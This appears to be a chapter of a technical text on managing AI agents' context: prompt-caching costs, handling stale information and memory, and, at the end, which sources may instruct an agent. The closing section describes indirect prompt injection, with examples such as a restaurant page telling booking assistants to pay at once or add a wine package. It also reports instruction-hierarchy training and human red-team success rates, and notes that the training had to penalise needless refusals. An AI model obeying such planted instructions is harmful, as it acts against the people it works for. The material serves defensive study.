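Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and computes an internal state for each token. That state depends on all the tokens before it but none after it. A provider can therefore store the states in a prefix cache and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. If one token changes, the provider has to process that token and everything after it again, even if the later text is the same.

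Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the company's API arranges every prompt in the order tools, system instructions, messages. Changing a tool's description therefore invalidates the whole cache, while changing a message invalidates only the cache from that message on. Cached text lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If the dinner agent waits twenty minutes for the manager to approve a deposit, its next call has to process the whole history again.

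The discount varies a lot between models. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens as of early December 2026. Prices in the last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, and the rest come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and an OpenAI help page.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cached as a share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
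| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

Storing text in a cache can cost extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text to the five-minute cache and twice the input price for the one-hour cache. Cache writes for GPT-6 Astra also cost 1.25 times its input price.

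*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much prompt caching saves in a research agent with a 10,000-token system prompt, using four models and 40 sessions for each model and setting. The baseline turned caching off by putting a unique identifier at the start of the prompt, where a timestamp would have the same effect. Compared with this baseline, the best caching strategy for each model cut costs by 41 to 80 percent and the wait for the first token by 6 to 31 percent.

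The researchers recommend caching only stable text, such as the system prompt, because storing tool results that are never reused can add delay. With GPT-4o, the first token arrived 8.8 percent later than without caching when everything was cached, but 30.9 percent sooner when only the system prompt was. However, the system prompt made up most of the reusable text in their sessions. In a long coding session the history is much larger, so leaving it uncached loses most of the discount on cached tokens.

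### Two worked examples

The agent from the earlier arithmetic starts with 10,000 fixed tokens, adds 2,000 per step, and sends 2.95 million tokens over 50 steps. If the harness only ever appends to the prompt, each token is new once and comes from the cache after that. There are 108,000 new tokens, so the other 2,842,000 are repeats. At a cached price of one tenth, the total is

$$108{,}000 + 0.1 \times 2{,}842{,}000 = 392{,}200$$

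token-equivalents, meaning the number of ordinary input tokens that would cost the same. This is 13 percent of the cost without reuse. A harness that puts the current time at the top of the system prompt pays for the full 2.95 million, or 7.5 times as much. If it caches only the 10,000 fixed tokens, as Lumer and colleagues advise for their setting, the total is still about 2.51 million.

The second example concerns removing text. Suppose the context contains 20,000 tokens of old search results, followed by 80,000 tokens of later history. Removing the search results shifts everything after them, so the provider must process the 80,000 tokens again. They cost 80,000 instead of 8,000, which is 72,000 extra. Each call then saves the 2,000 that the search results would have cost as cached text, so the removal pays for itself after 36 steps. In general, if $R$ is the number of tokens removed, $S$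 the number that follow them and $r$ the cached price as a share of the input price, the number of steps is

$$n = \frac{S\,(1 - r)}{R\,r}$$

| Cached price as a share of input | Cost of 50 append-only steps | Steps until the removal pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 2,950,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 392,000 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 250,000 | 76 |
| 0.025 | 179,000 | 156 |

These figures ignore the charge for writing to the cache. With a write price of 1.25, the 36 steps become 46 and the 156 become 196. The larger the discount on cached text, the less reason to remove text just to save money. On the models with the lowest cached prices, most sessions would end before the removal paid off.

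Price thresholds can reverse this. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates for prompts over 272,000 tokens, and the example agent passes that threshold at step 133. Removing the same 20,000 tokens at that step would keep the prompt below the threshold for a while and recover its cost within three calls.

The formula also shows why a harness should remove a lot at once. In the earlier example, clearing all but the last ten tool observations shrank the call at step 100 from 208,000 tokens to about 58,000. If the harness clears one more observation at every step, ten full steps follow each newly cleared observation, so the provider reprocesses about 20,000 tokens on every call. If cached tokens cost one tenth of the normal price, the shortened call at step 100 costs about 23,800 token-equivalents, more than the 22,600 for the full-length call. Clearing in large, infrequent batches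 keeps the cache intact between batches.

### ContextPipe

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPipe*, try to make these decisions in one place. They compare building a prompt to running a database query, where a planner also has to work within a fixed limit and make good use of a cache. Every call to the model goes through five phases:

1. *Plan* estimates how full the context will be, gives each section a token budget and decides how much to shorten.
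2. *Bind* loads the contents, such as the history, memories, tool definitions and skills.
3. *Optimize* puts the sections in order, shortens them if necessary and marks which parts the provider should cache.
4. *Execute* sends the request.
5. *Feedback* records how many tokens the call used and how many came from the cache, for the next Plan phase.

Plan's main measure is context pressure,

$$P = \frac{T + R}{L}$$

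where $T$ is the number of input tokens, $R$ the space reserved for the reply and $L$ the model's effective input limit. ContextPipe sets $R$ from earlier replies by the same model to the same type of request. It normally uses the 75th percentile, so three quarters of those replies would have fitted, and switches to the 95th after a request has been too long.

| Pressure | What ContextPipe does |
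|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | No shortening |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Removes definitions of tools that the agent is unlikely to need |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | Clears the oldest tool results and moves very large ones to disk |
| 0.90 and above | Also drops the oldest whole rounds of conversation |

With a limit of 128,000 tokens, an input of 92,000 and a reserve of 5,000, the pressure is 0.76, so ContextPipe clears old tool results. Without the reserve, the pressure would be 0.72, and ContextPipe would only remove tool definitions.

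ContextPipe sorts the sections from least to most changeable. Text that is the same in every session comes first, then text that stays fixed within a session, then text that can change at any step. The agent's identity and constraints always stay at the front, and ContextPipe never compresses them. It breaks ties by a fixed identifier, so the same inputs produce exactly the same prompt. It also records every change it makes or skips, with the reason, so a developer can see why text was missing from a particular call.

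Xu and colleagues compared ContextPipe with an append-only version on software tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They report 31 percent fewer tokens, 23 percent fewer model calls and 9 percent less response time. Those figures come from a statistical estimate that groups runs by task, and the plain averages are somewhat lower:

| Average per run | Append-only | ContextPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 1,045,222 | 730,978 |
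| Prompt tokens not in the cache | 46,581 | 99,967 |
| Share of prompt tokens from the cache | 95.3% | 86.2% |
| Model calls | 30.2 | 25.0 |
| Duration | 204 seconds | 188 seconds |

The test covered only three of 79 available tasks, with three runs each, so it can't establish whether ContextPipe solves as many tasks as the append-only version. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the sorting rule. The append-only version already took 95 percent of its prompt tokens from the cache, so the difference comes mainly from shortening the context.

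ContextPipe's prompts used fewer tokens than the append-only ones but cost about 11 percent more when cached text was priced at one tenth of the input price. They become cheaper only if cached text costs more than 14.5 percent of the input price. At 2.5 percent, as with Claude Fable 5.2, the same prompts would cost about 62 percent more. The agent also wrote 23.5 percent fewer output tokens with ContextPipe, which would offset some of the extra cost.

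The log of one run shows two drops in cache use that raised its cost. At call 13, ContextPipe started removing tool definitions, and the share of the prompt that came from the cache fell from 99 to 8 percent. At call 24, it started clearing tool results, and the share fell to 11 percent. Both times the share recovered on the next call. Removing tool definitions is the first and mildest form of shortening, but it was among the most disruptive because the definitions come so early in the prompt. Pressure was only 0.20 and 0.31 at those two calls, far below the stated thresholds, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why shortening began anyway.

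### When attention and cost pull apart

For new material that matters for the next action, position and cost don't conflict at first, because the end of the prompt is both a good position and the cheapest place to add text. But new steps soon leave that material far from the end. By step 50, an availability notice from step 30 has 40,000 tokens after it.

A short reminder solves this. If the harness moves 50 tokens of rules to the end before each call, the earlier history stays identical and the provider reprocesses only those 50 tokens. Over 50 steps this adds 2,500 token-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the append-only cost. Doing the same with a 20,000-token document would add 18,000 token-equivalents per call, so this is practical for a rule or a short list of what is done, but not for the harness's sources.

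Anthropic's interface stores the prompt up to a marked point and looks for earlier marked points that still match. Automatic caching puts the mark at the very end, after the reminder. The next call would then find no match, because the reminder has moved, so the developer has to set the mark just before the reminder.

Editing an early rule in the system prompt gives the model one clear version but forces the provider to process the whole conversation again. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) recommends sending the change as a new system instruction later in the conversation, which preserves the cache. Anthropic's interface also lets developers add or change a tool this way. Appending a new rule leaves the old one in the prompt, and Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that the model will often but not always follow the newer version. The new instruction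 should therefore name the rule it replaces.

Martin also advises switching models or effort settings at compaction, when there is a rewritten conversation to pay for anyway. Compaction is also a good time to correct the system prompt and remove replaced rules and unused tools.

Some corrections shouldn't wait until the next compaction. If an early summary contains a false goal, like the one that sent Gemini looking for tea, every step until then may build on it. Removing the false goal in the second worked example would cost 72 cents (72,000 token-equivalents at GPT-6 Astra's input price), far less than a deposit paid to the wrong restaurant.

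## Refresh: keeping the context true when the world changes

When an agent reads a file or web page, its working context gets a copy, which stays the same when the original changes. At step 31, the dinner agent's context still includes the page from step 6 that showed a room as free, although someone has since booked it.

An agent can also use old information when the new information is already in its context. The dinner agent has both headcounts and may still book for 40 people instead of 46. Sometimes new information makes an old fact wrong without mentioning it. Suppose the agent's first choice of restaurant is up two flights of stairs, and a colleague's email at step 25 mentions a new wheelchair. The plan no longer works, even though the email doesn't mention restaurants.

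These failures need different remedies. Reopening the page gives the agent the room's current availability, but it doesn't help an agent that overlooks the correct headcount already in its context.

### When the source changes and the context doesn't

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example from a small online shop. An agent reads a configuration file that sets the threshold for free shipping at 100. The threshold then drops to 50, but the agent doesn't see the edit. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly says no.

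The file's old contents are now a stale observation. Let $o_i = \text{read}_i(R)$ be what the agent got from source $R$ at step $i$. At a later step $j$, with working context $z_j$,

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in z_j \;\wedge\; o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

An observation is stale if it is still in the context and reading the source again would give a different result. Taken literally, this makes an observation of a restaurant's page stale even when only an advertisement on the page has changed, so a practical system has to work out which changes matter.

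The paper's system, Concord, works in three stages:

1. *Registration.* When a tool observation enters the context, Concord records its source, the source's version and the part that the agent read.
2. *Invalidation.* When a source changes, Concord looks up every observation that came from it, including those in other agents' contexts. An edit to line 200 of a file doesn't affect an agent that read only the first 50 lines.
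3. *Repair.* Concord can re-read the source and update the old text, attach a warning to it, leave it out of later prompts, or make the agent read the source again before continuing. Developers can choose a different policy for each source.

Concord's version for local files patches small changes in place, such as when a passage stays the same length and at most a fifth of its tokens differ. After a larger change, it removes the old text and tells the agent to re-read the file.

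The researchers tested this on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public question set whose answers combine facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and falsified key facts, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent read the false version, the test program restored the true one, so an agent that relied on its first reading would probably answer wrongly. The "alert" condition added a line naming the changed file. The "diff" condition gave the agent a tool that showed the change, and blocked its answer until it used the tool. The table gives correct answers out of 40 and total tokens.

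| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20, 590,000 | 15, 409,000 | 24, 563,000 |
| Alert | 26, 610,000 | 23, 431,000 | 31, 621,000 |
| Diff tool | 36, 1,079,000 | 31, 663,000 | 38, 903,000 |
| Concord | 40, 503,000 | 40, 390,000 | 40, 525,000 |
| Files true from the start | 40, 285,000 | 40, 220,000 | 40, 411,000 |

An alert helped mainly when the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it re-read a file after the alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Concord does not depend on the agent's reaction, and with all three models it used fewer tokens than even the condition without repair. But the token counts don't account for caching, and a repair in place makes the provider reprocess all the text after it.

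The researchers constructed these races, so the scores don't show how often agents meet such changes in real work. Even 40 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 percent. The test also measures repair more than detection. The prototype notices only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss a change that a developer makes to the configuration file in a text editor. A restaurant doesn't notify the agent when it rents out a room, so the harness has to check web pages at intervals or before relying on them.

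Concord also doesn't correct what the agent wrote based on a stale observation. If the dinner agent has chosen a restaurant because of the free room and drafted an invitation with the restaurant's address, updating the page changes neither the choice nor the invitation. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory system that follows such chains. Its benchmark has 100 cases in which one memory supports a second and the agent has used the second to form a third. When new evidence overturns the first, the system should also find the other two, without discarding a related memory that still holds.

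### When the new value is there and the model uses the old one

The simplest refresh is to read the source again and add the result to the end of the prompt. This preserves the cache, but the context then contains both the old and new values. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies how often models pick the old one (an old-value error).

In the basic test, the prompt assigns a variable one value after another among unrelated lines, then asks for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the variable had had only one value. At the same prompt length, its accuracy fell as old values accumulated, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values. In another test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

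This is clear progress since *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reported that accuracy on a similar task fell towards zero as overwritten values built up. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped little. Users will rarely notice when a model does make this mistake. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which covers 39 models, reports that more than 97 percent of wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty.

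Guo and colleagues found that frontier models often failed at a much harder task. The prompt lists which parcels are in the 16 slots of a warehouse, followed by a log of 2,048 operations. Each operation moves the contents of two to four slots around in a ring. The model has to ignore operations marked as aborted or as tests, then name the parcel in a particular slot at the end. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its replies hit the output limit. When given a snapshot of the final contents, both models answered all 40 correctly.

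This task tests whether a model can work out a state more than whether it can choose between an old value and a new one. No line of the log gives the slot's final contents, so the model has to trace a parcel through hundreds of moves, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. In one case Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then misread the next. All 13 of its completed wrong answers named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier, but slots change contents so often in these logs that this is true of almost any of the 16 parcels. An agent with a code tool could replay the log with a short program.

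Results were much better on tasks closer to office work, where revised requirements determined which venue to book or how to schedule two sessions. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts that contained the full history. The remaining replies were invalid, failed or cut off, and none made a choice based on old requirements. A current frontier model would therefore probably get the dinner agent's headcount right in most cases. Smaller models, which developers often use to save money, are more likely to get it wrong.

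### Why old values win

Guo and colleagues explain the simple old-value errors through attention. In their simplified one-layer model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. Let $s_c$ be the attention score of the current value, $s_1, \dots, s_k$ the scores of $k$ old values, and $T$ a constant that sets how strongly higher scores dominate. Then

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{e^{s_c/T} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

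If all the scores are equal, this is $1/(k+1)$. The current value wins half the time against one old value, a fifth of the time against four, and 1.5 percent of the time against 64. If its score is higher than the others by $\Delta$, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

The current value needs a lead $\Delta/T$ of about 2.2 to be chosen over one old value 90 percent of the time, and about 6.4 to be chosen over 64 old values at the same rate. The model can therefore represent the current value accurately and still answer with an old one, because the old values together receive more attention.

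Measurements inside small open models partly support this. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a simple classifier that read its internal state still gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent. Old values took 19.4 percentage points more of Qwen's attention in wrong answers than in correct ones. In Llama 3.1 8B the difference was only 1.2 points and could be chance. The scores are also not equal in practice. With four old values, Qwen gave the most recent one in 81 percent of its old-value errors, compared with the 25 percent expected from an even choice.

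The researchers then shifted attention towards the current value while the model was answering, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 42 to 89 percent. This method requires access to the model's internals and a program that tracks which value is current. A harness with such a program could instead state the value just before the question. Doing so raised Llama's accuracy to 65 percent and Mistral 7B's from 5 to 98 percent.

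Removing the old value would keep it from competing with the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of a single outdated statement. They gave models the latest statement of a fact along with three unrelated statements, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with an outdated version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 percent and Qwen3-14B's from 100 to 87.8 percent, although the prompt included the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

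These drops may exaggerate the effect of outdated text, because the "outdated" statements in this benchmark are often true in the real world. In one case, the newer statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the older one names Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it. The models may have relied on their training instead of the prompt. Training would not bias them toward the older statement after an ordinary change, such as a new headcount.

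### When nobody says that anything changed

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice that an event has made an old memory out of date. In its main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg and asks how to recover. An assistant that then suggests a cycle route has both facts in its records but has not connected them.

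The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as the leg affects the commute. Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for help with something that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the two halves.

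| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old belief | Task that depends on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

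Gemini usually identified a belief as out of date when asked about it directly, but answered as if the belief were still true when the user's question assumed it. This matters for agents because requests often contain assumptions. If the manager writes "now that the room upstairs is settled, choose the menu", the agent is likely to choose a menu even if the room is no longer settled.

Even LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, often found outdated memories but rarely updated them. When new evidence arrived, the outdated memory was among the three most similar entries in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 percent of those entries for an update. Both versions then stayed in the store. On questions that assumed the old belief, the assistant answered wrongly 99 percent of the time, even when the search had found the new evidence.

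CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, decides which memories still hold when new information arrives, rather than when a question does. It looks for old memories on the same subject and on subjects the change could affect, and a model marks each as valid, outdated, replaced or unresolved. When a question assumes something outdated, CUPMem rejects the assumption, which accounts for most of its lead over Gemini. It scored lower than Gemini on tasks where the assistant had to apply the change unprompted, although CUPMem used a much weaker model.

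Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The benchmark's correct answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Similarly, someone with a broken leg may still want a bicycle maintained. Low scores may therefore partly reflect reasonable caution. An agent that asks the user would often do better than one that silently rewrites its memory.

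### Expiry times

The cheapest remedy for outdated information is to give each item a lifetime, after which the harness removes it or fetches it again. If a fact changes at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the probability that it has changed by age $a$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda a}$. To keep this below $p$, the item has to expire at age

$$a_{\max} = \frac{-\ln(1 - p)}{\lambda}$$

If free rooms stay free for five days on average and the developer accepts a 5 percent risk that the page is out of date, the page should expire after about six hours. At the same risk, an allergy list that changes once a year could stay for almost 19 days. Developers have to guess these rates. Age is also a poor guide to whether some items still apply, because the instruction to ask before paying deposits is just as valid at step 200 as at step 2.

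Some memory systems use gradual decay instead. In *FadeMem* (2026), a model checks whether a new memory contradicts an old one. If it does, the system multiplies the old memory's strength $v_i$ by

$$\exp\left(-\rho \cdot \text{clip}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_i}{W_{\text{age}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)\right)$$

where $\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_i$ is the difference in age, $W_{\text{age}}$ a window in days and $\rho$ the strength of suppression. The rule suppresses an old memory least when the correction comes quickly. With $\rho = 1$ and a window of seven days, a headcount that the manager corrects after three hours keeps 98 percent of its strength. Decay of this type suits preferences that drift over months better than facts that someone has just corrected.

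### Checks before an action

A stale observation does the most damage when an agent acts on it, so a harness can check for changes at that point. The agent in Zed, a code editor, can't edit a file that has changed since the agent last read it. According to *Fix stale edits (#42895)*, the edit tool returns an error with an instruction to read the file again.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, extend this to several agents that share one folder. Their system, STORM, gives every file $g$ a version number, $\text{now}(g)$, which goes up with each edit. It also records $\text{seen}_i(g)$, the version that agent $i$ last read. Let $S_i$ be all the files that agent $i$ has read. The agent may write only if every one of them is still at that version:

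$$\text{seen}_i(g) = \text{now}(g) \quad \text{for every } g \in S_i$$

When STORM rejects a write, it returns the current contents of the target file, the changes to it and a list of the other outdated files. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5 percent of each project's tests, compared with 66.4 percent for a single agent and 63.8 percent for agents that worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent averaged higher than STORM, though STORM passed more tests in total because it did better on large projects. A single agent cost less per point with all three models.

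The more files an agent reads, the harder it is to meet the requirement that all of them be unchanged. If an agent has read 30 files and each has a 2 percent chance of changing before the agent's next write, STORM will reject 45 percent of its writes. But *CoAgent* (2026) argues that when one agent changes something another has read, the change usually invalidates nothing in the other agent's plan, as when someone adds a line to a log file.

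Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, therefore compare version checks with checks of the conditions that make an action safe. Suppose an agent wants to put a data snapshot into use because it has passed validation. A failed validation and a routine audit note both raise the snapshot's version from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation is a reason to stop. The researchers simulated such races in a database:

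| What the check compares | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether this record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three let an unsafe write through under the conditions the test covered. The 80 percent depends on the test's mix of changes, since a version check blocks every change to the record itself and no others. The weakness of checking conditions is that someone has to list them all. When the researchers added five hazards the list did not cover, all five got through.

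They also found that it is easy to make the mistake of letting the model supply the expected version number in a version check. In 43.7 percent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. When that number happened to match the new version, the unsafe write went through. This happened in 4.9 percent of all decisions, and in none when the harness recorded the version itself.

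The dinner agent's booking tool could confirm, just before paying, that the room is free that Thursday, holds 46 people and fits the budget. But *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that checks that run only when an agent writes data miss steps that write nothing. If the agent only tells the manager that the room is free, no check runs, and the manager may turn down another restaurant based on outdated information.

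### Memories with dates

A memory system can also store when each fact was true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes records with four times: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when something replaced it. The system needs to track both when a fact was true and when it was recorded because an agent often learns of a change late. If someone booked a meeting room on Monday and the agent found out on Wednesday, the record shows that the agent was wrong to say on Tuesday that the room was free, but that it had not yet learned of the booking.

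The system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) also stores a pointer from each fact to the one it replaced. It then retrieves only currently valid facts for a question about the present, but can still retrieve the old ones for a question about last week.

*Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) tests a dated memory on 130 real changes to software projects, such as a renamed function or a new version number. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value. When a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the memory marks the old fact as no longer valid. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 36.1 percent of the time with ordinary embedding search and 37.7 percent when a second model re-ranked the search results. With the dated memory, it did so at most 1.5 percent of the time.

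Yadav's company sells the system, and the test favours it in two ways. It uses only the 130 of 707 real fixes (18 percent) that the product's own software could reduce to a single changed value. The old and new statements also differed only in that value, with nothing to indicate which was newer. Dating each statement might have helped ordinary search almost as much, but the paper does not test this. During the study, Yadav also found that the system treated a simple change from "/API" to "/api" as a duplicate and kept the old value.

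Keeping old facts uses more storage and makes queries more complex, and according to the *Guide*, simple decay is enough for most short-lived agents. Merging similar facts to save space is risky. In the companion paper, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a version that merged them scored only 0.13 on recalling dialogue. Dates also don't settle conflicts between sources of unequal reliability, since the newest statement may come from the least reliable source.

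### A record of the current state

All of these methods still leave the model to work out the overall situation from separate facts. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, instead have the agent maintain an explicit description of the current state and act on that, not on its history. In their system, PoS, the description at step $t$ is

$$B_t = (W_t,\, G,\, \Delta_t^E,\, \Delta_t^A)$$

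$W_t$ lists the relevant people and things, their condition and how they relate, along with each entry's source and the agent's confidence in it. $G$ is the goal. $\Delta_t^E$ lists what the agent still has to find out, and $\Delta_t^A$ lists what it still has to do. For the dinner agent, $W_t$ would list the headcount as 46 and the first restaurant's room as taken. $\Delta_t^E$ would include whether the third restaurant can handle the allergies, and $\Delta_t^A$ would include getting the deposit approved.

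After each observation, the agent proposes an update. A separate checker looks for entries that contradict each other or the evidence, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and the agent revises the update before it takes effect. PoS also restricts the agent's next action when the agent seems to have stopped making progress. The table shows results with Qwen3.7-Plus, in percent. RCA-100 consists of faults in online services, and ClinDiag consists of medical cases.

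| Benchmark | Full history | Best of four other methods | PoS | PoS without the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| LOCA | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

PoS also had the best scores with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though stronger models have less room to improve. On ALFWorld, GLM-5.3's score rose only from 93.3 percent with the full history to 97.0 percent with PoS. Much of the benefit depends on the checker. Without it, PoS did worse on LOCA than the best other method, probably because nothing corrects the agent's mistakes when it acts only on its own description.

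On RCA-100, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens as the full history. The agent used a fifth fewer, but building and checking the description took 1.5 million tokens per case. PoS solved more cases, so the ratio was lower per correct diagnosis, at about 3.2 times as many tokens.

An occasional snapshot may give part of the benefit with much less work. In a small trial with four of the warehouse logs, Guo and colleagues inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from no correct answers to four. However, a program had computed that list, and a snapshot written by a model could contain errors. The harness should also keep the log in storage, because a record of the current state doesn't show how a value came about and can't be used to restore one that the agent overwrote by mistake.

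### How much freshness is worth paying for

Checking a source is worthwhile if the expected loss from using an outdated copy exceeds the cost $c$ of the check. If a mistake would cost $L$, the condition is

$$(1 - e^{-\lambda a})\,L > c$$

Suppose the dinner agent is about to pay a 200-euro deposit based on a page it read six hours ago, and free rooms stay free for five days on average. There is about a 5 percent chance that the room is gone, so the expected loss is about 10 euros. Re-reading that page takes about 6,700 tokens, which cost 7 cents at GPT-6 Astra's input price. Re-reading all nine pages at each of the 25 steps from 7 to 31 would take 1.5 million tokens and cost 15 dollars, not counting the cost of resending them in later prompts. Most of those pages are irrelevant to most of the steps.

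Some checks use no tokens because the harness can run them without the model. It can compare a file's version, or fetch a page and compare it with the stored copy. It then only has to show the model what changed.

Compaction makes outdated facts harder to detect. Once a summary contains only the statement that "the third restaurant has a free room", the harness can't trace it to the original page or detect when it goes out of date. For facts that change quickly, a summary should include the source and the time of reading, so the agent can recheck them before it pays.

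## Trust: which sources may instruct and which may only inform

Recording a text's source lets the agent recheck facts there and helps it judge how far to trust the text. Trust depends on both whether the source has authority to direct the agent and whether what it says is true, which people often treat as one question. For example, an office manager has authority to direct the agent even though they may be wrong about a restaurant's address, while the restaurant's page has no such authority even if every detail on it is accurate.

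| Source | What it may direct | What it is good evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Budget, date, deposits, final choice | The headcount |
| Restaurant's own page | Nothing | Its menu, prices and deposit terms |
| Review site | Nothing | How noisy the room is, with some doubt |
| Colleague's email | Nothing, unless the manager says so | That colleague's allergies |
| Agent's own notes | Nothing beyond what their sources could direct | Whatever their sources were good evidence for |

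Authority is a security problem because outsiders can put instructions in text they expect an agent to read, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Text written in good faith can mislead an agent in the same way. For example, an agent might find a two-year-old email in which a manager asked someone else to "please book the usual place" for another dinner, and treat it as a current instruction.

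### Ranking the sources

In 2024 OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which is the ranking behind its message roles and puts tool results last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $A_0$ be all possible replies and $S_i$ the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th source, counting from the top. The replies still allowed after that source are

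$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap S_i$$

If that set is empty, $A_i$ stays the same as $A_{i-1}$.

The manager's rule to ask before paying a deposit excludes every reply that pays at once. If a restaurant's text tells booking assistants to pay at once, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the restaurant's. But text that tells assistants to add the wine package conflicts with nothing, so under this formula the model would follow it. A ranking therefore also needs a rule that some sources can't give instructions at all. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, lists root, system, developer, user and guideline as levels of authority, with none for tool results.

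Whether text counts as instruction or information also depends on the situation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats every message as having an instruction part and a data part that change with the context. If the manager writes "follow the steps on the caterer's booking page", those steps become instructions, but only for that booking.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the ranking. Each training task combined a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a conflicting message that an attacking model wrote and revised over several attempts. A short program graded the reply. Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and on a fixed internal test of planted instructions it rose from 44 to 100 percent. Scores on science questions did not change, but the model's win rate in ordinary chats against o1, an older OpenAI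 model, fell from 71 to 66 percent. The training also needed tasks that penalised needless refusals, because a helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 without them.

People who could adapt their attacks still succeeded against the trained model. The researchers paid 127 testers to attack models on the same kinds of task as in training. The testers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one. Having the trained model also check each reply for violations reduced the rate to 7.1 percent. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still too high to give an agent unsupervised access to a bank account.

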